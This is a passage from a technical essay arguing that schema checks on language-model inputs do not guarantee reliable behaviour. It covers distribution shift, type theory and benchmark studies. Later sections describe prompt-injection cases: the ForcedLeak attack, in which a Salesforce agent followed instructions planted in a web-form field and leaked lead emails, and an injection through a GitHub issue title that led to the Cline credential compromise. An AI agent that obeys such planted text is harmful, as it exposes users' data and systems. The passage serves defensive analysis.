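or 0.04%. The probability that 3,000 random tests all pass is (1 − 0.0004)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 30%. So this shop has a fair chance of seeing a perfect score and concluding from the rule of three that the call fails less than once in 1,000 requests. It would be right, since the true rate is 1 in 2,500.

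The shop then starts selling in Portugal, and 30% of its requests have notes in Portuguese. We can assume that the Portuguese notes are otherwise like the earlier ones, and the same for the rest. Every request still passes the schema. The failure rate is now

R_U = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

or 12%. For a shop with 200,000 requests a year, this is a rise from about 80 wrong decisions to 24,000.

| | Under D | In use |
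|---|---|---|
| Share of notes in Portuguese | 0.1% | 30% |
| Failure rate on Portuguese notes | 40% | 40% |
| Failure rate on all other notes | 0% | 0% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.04% | 12% |
| Requests that pass the schema | 100% | 100% |

Portuguese notes have become 300 times as common, so w is 300. The bound is 300 × 0.04% = 12%, which equals the new failure rate because every failure is in the group that grew the most. The staff don't know the 0.04%, though. After a test run with no failures, they have only the upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so they could conclude only that the new failure rate is at most 30%.

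A sample of 3,000 notes contains three in Portuguese on average, and only 5% of samples contain none. In about five out of six clean runs, the staff have seen the model handle at least one Portuguese note correctly. Someone who checked the results for evidence about Portuguese would probably find some and be reassured.

*Domain adaptation*, a paper on learning from data of the wrong kind, examines whether a larger sample from one distribution can replace a sample from another. For the shop's tests it can, but the staff would need 300 times as many clean tests, or 900,000, to bring the limit on failures in use down to 1 in 1,000. A run of that size wouldn't be clean, because it would contain about 360 failures, all in Portuguese, and somebody would notice them.

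They could also reweight the tests they have. If the shop knows that 30% of its new requests are in Portuguese, it can count each Portuguese failure in the sample 300 times. One failure in 3,000 gives an estimate of 10%, two give 20%, and over many repetitions the estimates average the correct 12%. But in 30% of repetitions the sample has no failures, so the estimate is zero. The estimate also depends on having the right ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, if we count each failure as 1 and each success as 0, the average error from a wrong ratio is at most the average size of the mistake in the ratio over D. If the shop expected 10% of notes to be in Portuguese instead of 30%, it would count each failure 100 times, and its estimates would average 4%.

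The easiest remedy is to test Portuguese notes separately. If 40% of them fail, a sample of ten would all pass only 0.6% of the time. But someone has to think of testing Portuguese first, and nothing in the schema suggests it.

### Why types achieve more in ordinary languages

In a language with a sound type system, passing the type checker guarantees something about every run of the program, including runs on inputs that nobody tested. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, trace the idea to Robin Milner, who proved in 1978 that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The proof now usually shows that a well-typed program stays well-typed as it runs (preservation), and that a well-typed program has either finished or has a well-defined next step (progress). Together, these mean that the program never reaches an operation that the language has no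 rule for, such as adding a number to a function.

Both parts depend on the checker having examined the whole program, including the body of every function. If a programmer declares that a function takes an order and returns an amount, the checker examines the function's code to confirm that it returns an amount. For the refund call, the program checks the record before the call and can check the reply afterwards, but no type checker examines how the model produces the reply from the record. A checker could examine the code that runs the model, which is mostly arithmetic on large arrays, but this would establish only that the arithmetic is well-defined and produces tokens.

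Ordinary programming languages have a similar gap. Timany and colleagues point out that most "safe" languages let programmers switch off the checks in places, as Rust does with blocks marked `unsafe`. Programmers then argue informally that the unchecked code is harmless because they have put it behind a safe interface, but the usual soundness theorem doesn't cover such programs. Timany and colleagues recommend a different theorem, in which a piece of code has a type if its observable behaviour fits the type, however it works inside. Someone still has to prove that the behaviour fits. For the refund call, this is easy to prove for the type "one of three words", because the code replaces any unexpected reply with "refer", but there is no such proof for the type "the decision that the refund policy calls for".

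A program that mixes checked and unchecked code can test values as they cross the boundary between the two. *Well-typed programs can't be blamed* (Wadler and Findler, 2009) studies a language that does this. Suppose a programmer declares that a function that subtracts 2 from a whole number takes non-negative numbers to non-negative numbers. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary function on the integers satisfies such a declaration, so the language tests each argument and result as the program runs. An argument of 1 passes, but the result, −1, fails, and the language assigns the blame to the function. Wadler and Findler prove that when such a mixed program goes wrong, the fault always lies with the less precisely typed side. This helps find faults only after a test has failed, and a wrong "approve" passes the test because it is one of the three permitted words.

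Some types guarantee much more than the absence of crashes. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, offers to state a theorem about a function after seeing only its type. His first example is a function r that takes a list of elements of any type X and returns a list of the same type:

r : ∀X. X* → X*

Here X* means "list of X". Since r must work for every X, it has no operations it could apply to the elements. It can reorder them, drop some or repeat some, but its choice cannot depend on what they are. So if a is any function on single elements and a* applies it to each element of a list,

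a* ∘ r = r ∘ a*

That is, rearranging a list and then converting its elements gives the same result as converting them first. Reversing the letters a, b, c and then replacing each with its character code gives 99, 98, 97, and so does replacing them first and then reversing. A function that removes odd numbers does not have this property. Removing the odd numbers from 1, 2, 3 leaves 2, and adding one gives 3. Adding one first gives 2, 3, 4, and removing the odd numbers then leaves 2 and 4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the function works only on lists of integers and so doesn't have the type of r.

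This property is called parametricity. *Formal Parametric Polymorphism* (Abadi, Cardelli and Curien, 1993) defines a function as parametric if its behaviour does not depend on the type at which the program uses it. Wadler's theorems follow from John Reynolds's abstraction theorem. A type alone seems enough to predict behaviour, which is what one would want from a schema.

But the theorem holds only for functions written in the polymorphic lambda calculus, a small language whose rules keep a function from inspecting values of unknown type. Wadler shows that adding just one operation, a test of whether any two values are equal, makes the theorem false. A function of the same type as r could then remove duplicates. Applied to 1, 2, it would leave both, and replacing each with 0 would give 0, 0. Replacing them first and then removing duplicates would give a single 0.

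*Parametricity*, a chapter from Cambridge's computer science department, describes parametricity as hiding details of the outside world from an implementation. Rendering does the reverse by turning the field names and every value the template includes into text, and the model's reply can depend on any of it. Renaming "changed_mind" to "R5" therefore leaves conventional code unaffected but changes the model's input.

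The shop can use the same idea on a small scale by leaving a field out of the prompt. If the template omits the order number, the model's reply cannot depend on it, however the model was trained. This holds for every order number, so passing the schema check is enough to justify the claim. A new order number also no longer makes a request new to the model.

Type checking can give strong guarantees about a model's work if the model writes the function body and a checker examines it. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model answers a request by writing a program in Haskell, whose types also record whether a program may read files, use the network and so on. The system runs the program only if it passes the type checker. The paper's example is a public calculator for which every program must have the type of a plain integer. If a user asks it to delete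 all the files on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may well write a program that does so, but the checker rejects it because a program that deletes files does not have that type. The guarantee covers every program the model could write, so it holds without anyone knowing how the model behaves on such requests.

The guarantee covers only effects, so the calculator can still return the wrong factorial. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) notes that excluding ill-typed programs from a model's output cannot improve the mix of well-typed ones and may make it worse. In one of its examples, the model instead produces another program that is well-typed but still incorrect.

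### Objections

Ordinary typed functions have unchecked preconditions too. A square root function may accept any real number, including −4, which has no real square root, and programmers use it without worrying about distributions. *Type Safety*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about division, since 3 divided by 0 is well-typed but undefined. The chapter gives two remedies, a stronger type system that excludes zero or a run-time check, and says that the run-time check is more common.

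Both remedies are possible because someone can write down the missing precondition. For the square root, it is x ≥ 0, which a program can test with one comparison. Weng and colleagues give a similar example for model calls, in which the program must have a company's stock ticker before it requests information about the company. The refund call also has preconditions like these, and the shop should check them. The remaining condition is that the model decides correctly on records like this one, and nobody knows how to write that as a test on x.

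The objection is correct that the licensing rule applies to all code. A conventional function tested on past data but never proved correct can also fail on new valid inputs. But a programmer can read the function and see which inputs it treats alike. If it uses a single comparison to charge £5 for parcels under 2 kg and £9 for heavier ones, one test each below, at and above 2 kg is enough to cover every weight. Nobody can currently tell from inspecting a model which refund notes it treats alike.

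A second objection is that the shop should write a tighter schema, and often it should. Values that the schema excludes can't cause failures, and narrowing the type can't make the worst case worse. If the type becomes small enough to test every value, the shop can meet the rule for licensing a claim.

With free-text notes, though, a schema can rarely separate the ones the model handles well from the ones it doesn't. The second shop might try to exclude Portuguese by allowing only the letters of the English alphabet. "A chaleira chegou com a tampa rachada" (the kettle arrived with a cracked lid) would still pass, while a German customer's note ending in "schöne Grüße" would be rejected. A tighter schema can also make the old test result misleading. Suppose the new rules reject half of the requests under D, and the model would have handled all of those correctly. The same failures are now spread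 over half as many requests, so the failure rate doubles. The staff would have to recompute the result from the test requests that still pass the schema, which leaves them with a smaller sample.

Perhaps the staff could avoid the problem by generating tests from the schema. Tools for testing ordinary code routinely do this, and they are good at finding neglected cases such as an empty note or an amount of 0. If the tests sample the whole type, it seems no valid input could fall outside the tested conditions.

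Sampling evenly from the whole type almost never produces a note that a person would write. Even if we allow only the 95 printable characters of basic English text, about 99% of all notes up to the limit are exactly 2,000 characters long, and practically all of those are gibberish. The model might reply "refer" to all 3,000 such tests, and the staff might agree each time. If a real note's exact text has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ in use, that is about 10³⁸⁹⁵ times its probability in these tests. The bound is therefore far weaker than it would be with last year's requests, even though the tests could include any valid note.

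A better generator would write plausible notes, perhaps with the help of another model, and combine them with every reason code and currency. These tests are well worth running because they can include the contradictory requests and the Portuguese ones that a random sample of last year's requests would mostly miss. But D is now the generator's process for writing notes, and the shop needs a reason to think that its customers' notes cause no more failures than the generator's.

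The last objection is that a sufficiently capable model may be reliable on every valid record. If it is, the inference holds. If we knew that f(x) was at most 1 in 1,000 for every valid record, we would know that every U had a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the shop would only need to check that its records pass the schema. The 40% failure rate on Portuguese notes is invented, and a current model may well be about as reliable in Portuguese as in English.

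However, this is a claim about the model, and the schema provides no evidence for it. The evidence has to come from testing the model in many languages, on contradictory and badly written notes, and against people trying to fool it. Good results would make the missing premise more plausible for this shop, and they are probably why many developers are comfortable without it. But the tests would cover only a sample of valid records, and the premise has to hold for all of them, including the one an adversary would pick.

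For the refund call, the claim can't be fully true, because an honest customer and a fraudster can send the same record. If the model approves that record with probability q, it wrongly refuses the honest customer with probability 1 − q and wrongly pays the fraudster with probability q. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, however capable the model is.

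## Ordinary valid values that change a model's behaviour

The failure rates in the Portuguese example were invented. Researchers measure how much f(x) differs between valid records in practice by changing the value in one slot, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and counting the correct replies. The values are everyday names, numbers and phrasings that any sensible schema would accept, and they aren't chosen to fool the model.

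If the values of a type were interchangeable, the model would be equally reliable whichever one filled the slot. The correct reply might change with the value, as when the slot holds a number in a sum, but the model's chance of giving the correct reply would not. Parametricity guarantees a similar property for certain functions, but someone has to measure whether a model has it.

A change of value may affect a model's behaviour because the new value is rare in the model's training data, because it carries information about a person or a situation, or because it puts the same content in a different form. A schema can do something about rare values but very little about the other two causes.

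### Rare values

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". There are 25 possible shifts, so a call that decodes such messages could declare the shift as an integer from 1 to 25. The decoding steps are the same for every value.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 100 English sentences at each shift. Every prompt stated the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at shift 1 and 76% at shift 3, but only 2% at shift 2. It decoded at least half at shift 13, and less than 3% at each of the 22 shifts other than 1, 3 and 13. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at shift 13 and none at any other shift.

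GPT-4 did far better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 2, so counting further along the alphabet can't be what made the task hard. The easier shifts, 1, 3 and 13, are ones people write about. Explanations of ciphers tend to start with 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and online message boards use 13 by convention. In a large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found 13 over 100 times as often as 12. Frequency doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, the most common shift. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's training data may differ from the collection they counted.

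Sorting is a check on this explanation. A schema for a sorting call might have a field that permits only two values, one for each direction. GPT-4 sorted lists of words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% of the time in reverse. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse. For numbers, where the two directions come up about equally often, the scores were 82% and 80%.

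A range limit would have done little for the cipher call. Limiting the shift to between 1 and 3 still allows 2, where GPT-4 nearly always failed, and excludes 13. An `enum` of 1, 3 and 13 would have excluded the bad values, but someone would first have had to find out which ones they were. Even then, accuracy would still have depended on the hidden message. On a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of English words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, and a schema would accept both kinds because both are strings of letters.

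These results are old, and later models have closed much of the gap. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o at the end of 2024. On texts made of English words, the model decoded 100% at shift 3, 80% at shift 6 and 68% at shift 9, but it encoded only 64% at shift 3 and none at shifts 6 and 9. When it was asked for a Python function as well as an answer, every function ran and gave the correct output at every shift, although the model's own answers were often wrong.

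Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before replying, do better still. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the earlier work with OpenAI's o1-preview. The model scored about the same at shifts 13 and 12 when the hidden text was likely English, but did better at 13 when the text was less likely. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely text to 92% for the most likely. Even where accuracy was about equal, it produced far more intermediate tokens at 12, the rarer shift.

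The most reassuring figure comes from *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested decoding at all 25 shifts with 25 seven-letter words at each. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 98.4% right, or ten mistakes in 625. Even if all ten fell on a single shift, accuracy there would still be 60%, so no shift could have accuracy near GPT-4's 2%. But the words were all likely ones, so the test leaves out the condition in which o1-preview did worst. The o3-mini result is also little guide to how cheaper models perform. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, got 0.8%.

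### One school problem, 50 sets of names and numbers

Many programs put names and quantities into a fixed template. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics questions, into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They set conditions to keep the problems sensible, for instance that the answer must be a whole number. A schema for one of these templates, with string fields for the names and integer fields for the quantities, would accept all 50 variants.

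Each prompt included eight worked examples before the question. The variants form 50 sets of 100 questions, with one question per template in each set. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score across those sets.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average on variants | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.56 points |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 2.99 points |
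| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.87 points |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.82 points |

Scores moved less when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the overall drop as a sign that models match patterns from training instead of reasoning. They also suggest another explanation, that some models had seen the original questions in training. If so, the score on the originals was too high, and the variants are not unusually hard.

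There is also a dispute about whether most of the drops are real. To test them, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked whether a model's 50 variant scores differed from its original score, treating the original score as a fixed number. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a blog post for the ICLR conference, because the original score is itself a measurement on a sample. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 96%, chance alone gives a standard error of

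√(0.96 × 0.04 / 100) ≈ 0.02

or two percentage points. The 3.3-point drop for o1-preview is less than twice that, so it could easily be luck. In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, though they defend their own.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the smaller open models. They used a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others, so they did not count 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent tests. They found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the variants generally had larger numbers than the original questions. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8.

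A schema could help here, since a `maximum` on each quantity keeps large numbers out. Having the model write code also helps. For Phi-2, the gap between originals and variants disappeared when the model wrote a Python function and an interpreter did the arithmetic.

A stable average doesn't make the values interchangeable, though. GPT-4o's average barely moved, but its results on particular variants did. Mirzadeh and colleagues had it choose the likeliest token at each step, so if names and numbers made no difference, it would get either all 50 variants of a problem right or all 50 wrong. Every set would then have the same score. Let pᵢ be the share of variants of problem i that the model gets right. The number of correct answers in a set has variance

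Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

which for GPT-4o is 1.87², or about 3.5. The average number of wrong answers in a set, Σ (1 − pᵢ), is 5.1. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that, after the model has got one variant wrong, it gets another variant of the same problem right. This comes to roughly two in three. Some of these changes may be noise, because commercial models don't always give the same answer twice even at this setting. Still, most of GPT-4o's mistakes seem to depend on which values filled the slots, and no range or list of names would have picked them out.

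### Names, gender and other context

Even a common name can affect a model's reply, because names carry information about gender, age and ethnic background. Economists have long studied employers by sending out CVs that are identical except for the name and counting the replies. The same method works for a model, using inputs that differ only in the name. Both inputs pass the schema check, because the schema only requires the name to be a string, perhaps with a length limit.

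In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and white. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest, and the results depended heavily on the sentence. However, the models had almost no other information to base their choice on, so a slight tendency could decide the outcome. In a loan application, a model would also have the applicant's income, debts and repayment history to weigh.

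When a model has a full application to judge, the effect of a name can be too small to detect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the name in job applications, loan applications and medical triage. They fixed 36 comparisons in advance. With that many independent comparisons, at least one would look significant by chance 84% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁶), so they corrected for this, and none of the 36 remained significant. Whether they asked for a rating or a ranking mattered about as much as the demographic differences did. The same paper describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different signals of the same group change replies in ways that only partly overlap. Finding no effect for one set of names therefore doesn't rule one out for other names, let alone for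 other signals of group membership.

Results from medical messages are more worrying. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered non-clinical parts of patients' messages, including wording, spelling and markers of gender, and found that the models' treatment advice changed. Gourabathina told MIT News that such models are often trained and tested on exam questions but then used for quite different work, such as judging how severe a case is. That is a change from D to U, and a schema for patient messages would not detect it.

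*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how language models and human clinicians respond to patient descriptions that vary in gender or writing style but keep the same clinical content. The models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did.

No schema type can distinguish a name that shifts the model's answer from one that does not. A list of approved names would be absurd, and the problem is that the model responds differently to two names, not that either name is wrong. The developer can leave the name out of the prompt, like the order number in the refund call, but the rest of the record may reveal the same information. The pain-management audit cites findings that dialect alone can change a model's decisions, and that the prose of a CV can reveal a candidate's background even without the identifying details. In medicine, leaving out a patient's sex could also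 remove information the model needs.

Context can mislead a model even when it reveals nothing about a person. In another part of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to maths word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With remarks like this, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

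These drops are much larger than those for names and numbers, but it's less clear that they reflect errors of reasoning. People don't usually mention the size of five kiwis for no reason, so a reader may suspect that the small ones shouldn't be counted. Newer models seem to handle plainly irrelevant remarks well, but have more trouble with remarks that a careful person might also act on. A typed call with a comment field accepts both kinds, and customers often write them. For example, someone who wants a refund for a kettle may mention that the toaster from the same shop was fine.

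### The same content in a different form

Typing errors, extra spaces and a change from full sentences to notes should not change a model's reply if the meaning stays the same. This is hard to test because these surface features can carry meaning themselves. Many spelling mistakes may suggest that the patient is in pain or in a hurry, and a hesitant tone may suggest doubt about the symptoms. *The MedPerturb Dataset* also changes the format of its patient descriptions, and notes that some of the new versions may hide or play down clinical details. If the advice changes for those versions, the model may be responding to the loss of clinical detail.

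Changes to the template avoid this difficulty because the record stays the same. When Chen and colleagues prompted o3-mini to identify a strategy before solving the cipher, its score at the highest setting on the same 625 words fell from 98.4% to 24.6%. They attributed the drop to answers in the wrong format, so the model may often have decoded the word correctly, but the result is still a failure for a program that reads the reply automatically. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in their prompts, Llama-3-8B began to return large numbers of empty answers.

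A schema can reject some of these variations. A `pattern` could forbid double spaces, though having the program remove them would be kinder to users. Code can put numbers, dates and line breaks into one standard form before rendering, so that tests and live requests format them the same way. Spelling is harder to standardise, because correcting it takes a dictionary or another model, both of which make mistakes, and a correction can change the meaning. It is probably better to leave spelling errors in and include plenty of them in the test set.

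### How much variation remains

For school arithmetic on a strong model, swapping ordinary names and moderate numbers changes average accuracy by 0.1 to 3 percentage points, and the three-point change may be due to chance. For shift ciphers, reasoning models mostly no longer show the enormous accuracy gaps seen in 2023 when the answer is likely text. o1-preview was still much less accurate when the answer was unlikely text, and small open models remain poor at the task. In judgements about people, the effect of a name ranges from undetectable to clearly measurable, depending on the question and the names. Developers have the most reason to expect ordinary wording to matter when a model gives medical advice.

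Whether the remaining variation is small enough to ignore depends on the error rate that the program can tolerate. If a tool sorts customer comments into rough topics and one mistake in 20 does no harm, a difference of one point between common names is not worth pursuing. A shop that relies on a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 is in a different position, because experiments with 100 or 625 questions can't detect differences on that scale. Suppose that one reason code has a failure rate of 0.1% and another has 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the staff would need about

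7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

tests of each code, where 7.84 is the standard factor for those two percentages. For all six reason codes, that makes about 141,000 tests, and the shop receives only 200,000 requests in a year.

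## Free-text fields inside a schema

The staff could test part of the refund call completely. The reason code, the currency and the amount allow

6 × 4 × 501 = 12,024

combinations, and a program could run the call on every one of them with the same note and order number. The customer's note makes this hopeless, because even the 95 printable characters of basic English text allow about 10³⁹⁵⁵ notes of the full 2,000 characters. If the shop fixed the other three fields at a single value each, the number of valid records would fall by a factor of 12,024. Shortening the note's limit from 2,000 characters to 1,998 would have nearly the same effect, since 95² is 9,025.

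The note is a problem because customers can write in it whatever the schema keeps out of the other fields. The schema rejects an amount of 640, but it accepts a note saying that the machine cost 640 and asking for all of it back. None of the six reason codes means "your manager has already agreed to this", but a customer can write that in the note. A large type isn't a problem in itself, since findMax accepts infinitely many lists and a proof covers them all.

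Conventional code still benefits from the limits. The program that pays the refund takes the figure from the `amount` field, so it can't pay out 640. But the model receives the fields and the note as one text, so its reply may depend on either figure.

### Notes that fail without an attacker

Most troublesome notes are probably honest. One customer picks "other" and asks about Sunday opening hours. Another reports a parcel missing and then describes how well the product works. A third writes that the kettle in this order arrived cracked and the toaster from last month's order never came.

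The third record is valid because it has the one order number, one amount and one reason code that the schema allows, but one reply can't answer both complaints. If the model replies "approve", the program refunds the kettle and the complaint about the toaster goes unanswered. No error appears, because the input passed its check and the reply is one of the three permitted words.

The shop can instruct the model in the template to reply "refer" if a note mentions a second order or gives no reason for a refund, and the staff can write a few dozen such notes to test the instruction. The shop can also add a button to the web form for adding another order, although some customers won't notice it.

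Honest notes also contain instructions. A customer might reasonably write to a shop, "Please approve this quickly, I fly on Friday." The staff want the model to consider such a request without obeying it, which is harder to specify than "ignore all instructions in the note".

### How a note becomes an instruction

In a prompt injection, someone puts text in the data, and the model treats that text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C defines the weakness as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the reply as if there were a robust boundary between the two.

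In the refund call, suppose the customer's note includes a sentence telling the reader to approve the request. The validator accepts the note because it is a string of at most 2,000 characters. The note then appears in the rendered prompt a few lines below the shop's instructions, and the model computes its reply from the whole sequence. Both the shop's sentences and the customer's are English text addressed to whoever is triaging the request. The model may have learned to favour the shop's, but no component of the system enforces this.

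SQL injection looks similar. If the shop's program pastes each note between quotation marks in a database command, a customer who types a quotation mark can end the string early, and the database will parse the rest of the note as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this because the database parses the command before filling in the note. No string can then run as SQL, so checking that the note is a string is enough to guarantee that it won't.

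David C argues that security professionals who apply this remedy to language models misunderstand the problem. A database has separate procedures for executing commands and storing values, and a parameterised query prevents a given piece of text from being executed as a command. A model has only one procedure, predicting the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

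*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, makes a stronger claim. It offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. Even if the proof is right, it rules out only perfection, and most organizations could tolerate an attack that worked once in a billion attempts. The preprint also compares models with ordinary computers, which keep code and data in the same memory. Engineers made these computers much safer by combining protections in the hardware, the running system and the programming language.

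David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. A developer who accepts this description assumes an attacker can control the model and asks what the attacker would gain. In the refund call, the surrounding code turns any unexpected reply into "refer", so an attacker with complete control over the model can only choose among three words. That could cost the shop up to 500 per request, but it can't delete an order or reveal another customer's address. The loss is much greater if the model can use tools.

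### ForcedLeak

Noma Security, which protects AI systems, demonstrated such a loss in 2025 on a Salesforce product. Salesforce makes software for keeping customer records, and its Web-to-Lead feature provides a form for a company's website. Each entry becomes a "lead", or potential customer, in the company's database. Employees can then ask Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, to deal with it.

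Noma's report *ForcedLeak* (2025) compares how well each of the form's fields could hold an injection. The first name and company fields accepted up to 40 characters, and the surname and email fields up to 80. Noma considered both limits too short. The Description field was the most suitable because it accepted up to 42,000 characters.

A length check confirms that a first name has at most 40 characters and a Description at most 42,000, but the Description can still contain several thousand words on any subject.

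Noma's researchers submitted a lead with instructions in the Description field. Then, acting as an employee, they asked the agent to look at the lead, answer its questions and draft an email with the results. The agent retrieved the record and followed the instructions in it along with the employee's. It looked up the email addresses of other leads in the database and put them in an image URL, so that requesting the image sent them to a server Noma controlled.

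The employee had asked for some of this, since the agent was supposed to answer the lead's questions. A question about prices and a question about other people's email addresses are both well formed, so no rule about the form of a Description will separate them, but a rule about permissions could. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who fills in a web form has no right to see the other leads, so an agent reading the stranger's text shouldn't be able to retrieve them.

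Salesforce guarded against this kind of leak with a list of the domains from which its pages could load images. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The list was itself a check on values, and Noma's address passed because its domain was listed. Once the registration expired, there was no longer a reason to trust the domain, but comparing strings could not detect that.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce recovered the domain. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that on 8 September Salesforce began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the company describes this as a control on data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it evidently expects some injections to still succeed.

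In August, before Noma published its report, Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation before its agents took certain actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason but don't mention ForcedLeak. This requirement and the list of trusted addresses both restrict what an agent can do, but neither changes which Descriptions are valid. However, Noma also advised customers to validate their input strictly and look for injections in every field that outsiders can fill in.

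### Shorter fields

A field limited to 40 or 80 characters can still admit a harmful instruction. Fields of that length were too short for Noma's attack because it needed several steps, but telling a model to approve a refund takes only about 20 characters. An honest complaint such as "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid." takes 38. A limit short enough to exclude the instruction would also exclude the complaint, and it would still allow more than 10³⁷ possible notes.

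Length limits on individual fields don't prevent someone from splitting an instruction across several of them, such as a first name, a surname and a company. A validator checks each field separately, but a template often prints them on neighbouring lines. The four short fields in the Salesforce form hold 240 characters in total. Whether a model would follow an instruction split this way needs to be tested.

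Titles, file names and display names are easy to overlook because programmers think of them as labels. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up an agent to sort issues, the problem reports that people file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that any GitHub user could open an issue, and that the agent could run commands on its machine. An attacker could therefore run code there by putting instructions in an issue's title. The agent's job had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. By planting files in that store, the attacker could reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

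The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within half an hour. But while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, somebody used the still-active credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' computers. That version was available for about eight hours.

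Rizwan's account describes how an attack through a title could work. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a researcher's newsletter, traces the actual break-in to an issue whose title contained an injection. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious. With the same access, the attacker could have published something much worse. Cline has since decided to make any future automation of this kind read-only, with no ability to run commands.

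A length limit still lets the shop cap the cost of a call and be sure that the prompt fits, whatever a customer writes. Many tokenizers work on bytes, and a character takes up at most four bytes in the usual encoding, so a note of 2,000 characters can't produce more than 8,000 tokens if the template prints it unchanged. The limit only works if the shop enforces it where it makes the call. NVD's *CVE-2025-23041 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a web-form product, Umbraco Forms, that checked its character limits only in the visitor's browser, so anyone who sent data directly to the server could ignore them.

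### Character patterns

The shop could restrict the note to letters, digits, spaces and ordinary punctuation. Valid notes would then contain no line breaks, so customers could no longer forge a line beginning with "amount:". They would also contain no invisible characters, which staff wouldn't see on the screen but which would still reach the model. The schema check can guarantee both properties because they hold for every note that matches the pattern. To avoid rejecting notes written in paragraphs, the program can replace line breaks with spaces before validation.

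The pattern does little against an instruction in plain English, which uses the same characters as a complaint. In SQL, a programmer can identify the dangerous character, the quotation mark that ends the string, but prompts have no equivalent character.

Some developers instead reject notes that contain phrases from known attacks, a rule that JSON Schema can express by combining `not` with `pattern`. David C warns against relying on such lists, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The lists also block harmless notes that a refund desk needs to read, such as "Please ignore my previous message, the parcel has turned up." *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have built a test set, NotInject, from harmless prompts that contain such trigger words.

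### Delimiters, escaping and labels

The shop can also accept any note and mark where it begins and ends. A fixed marker is weak because a customer who learns it can type it, so suppose the template surrounds each note with a fresh random string of 16 letters and digits. There are 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, such strings. A note of 2,000 characters contains at most 1,985 stretches of that length, so the chance that one of them matches is at most

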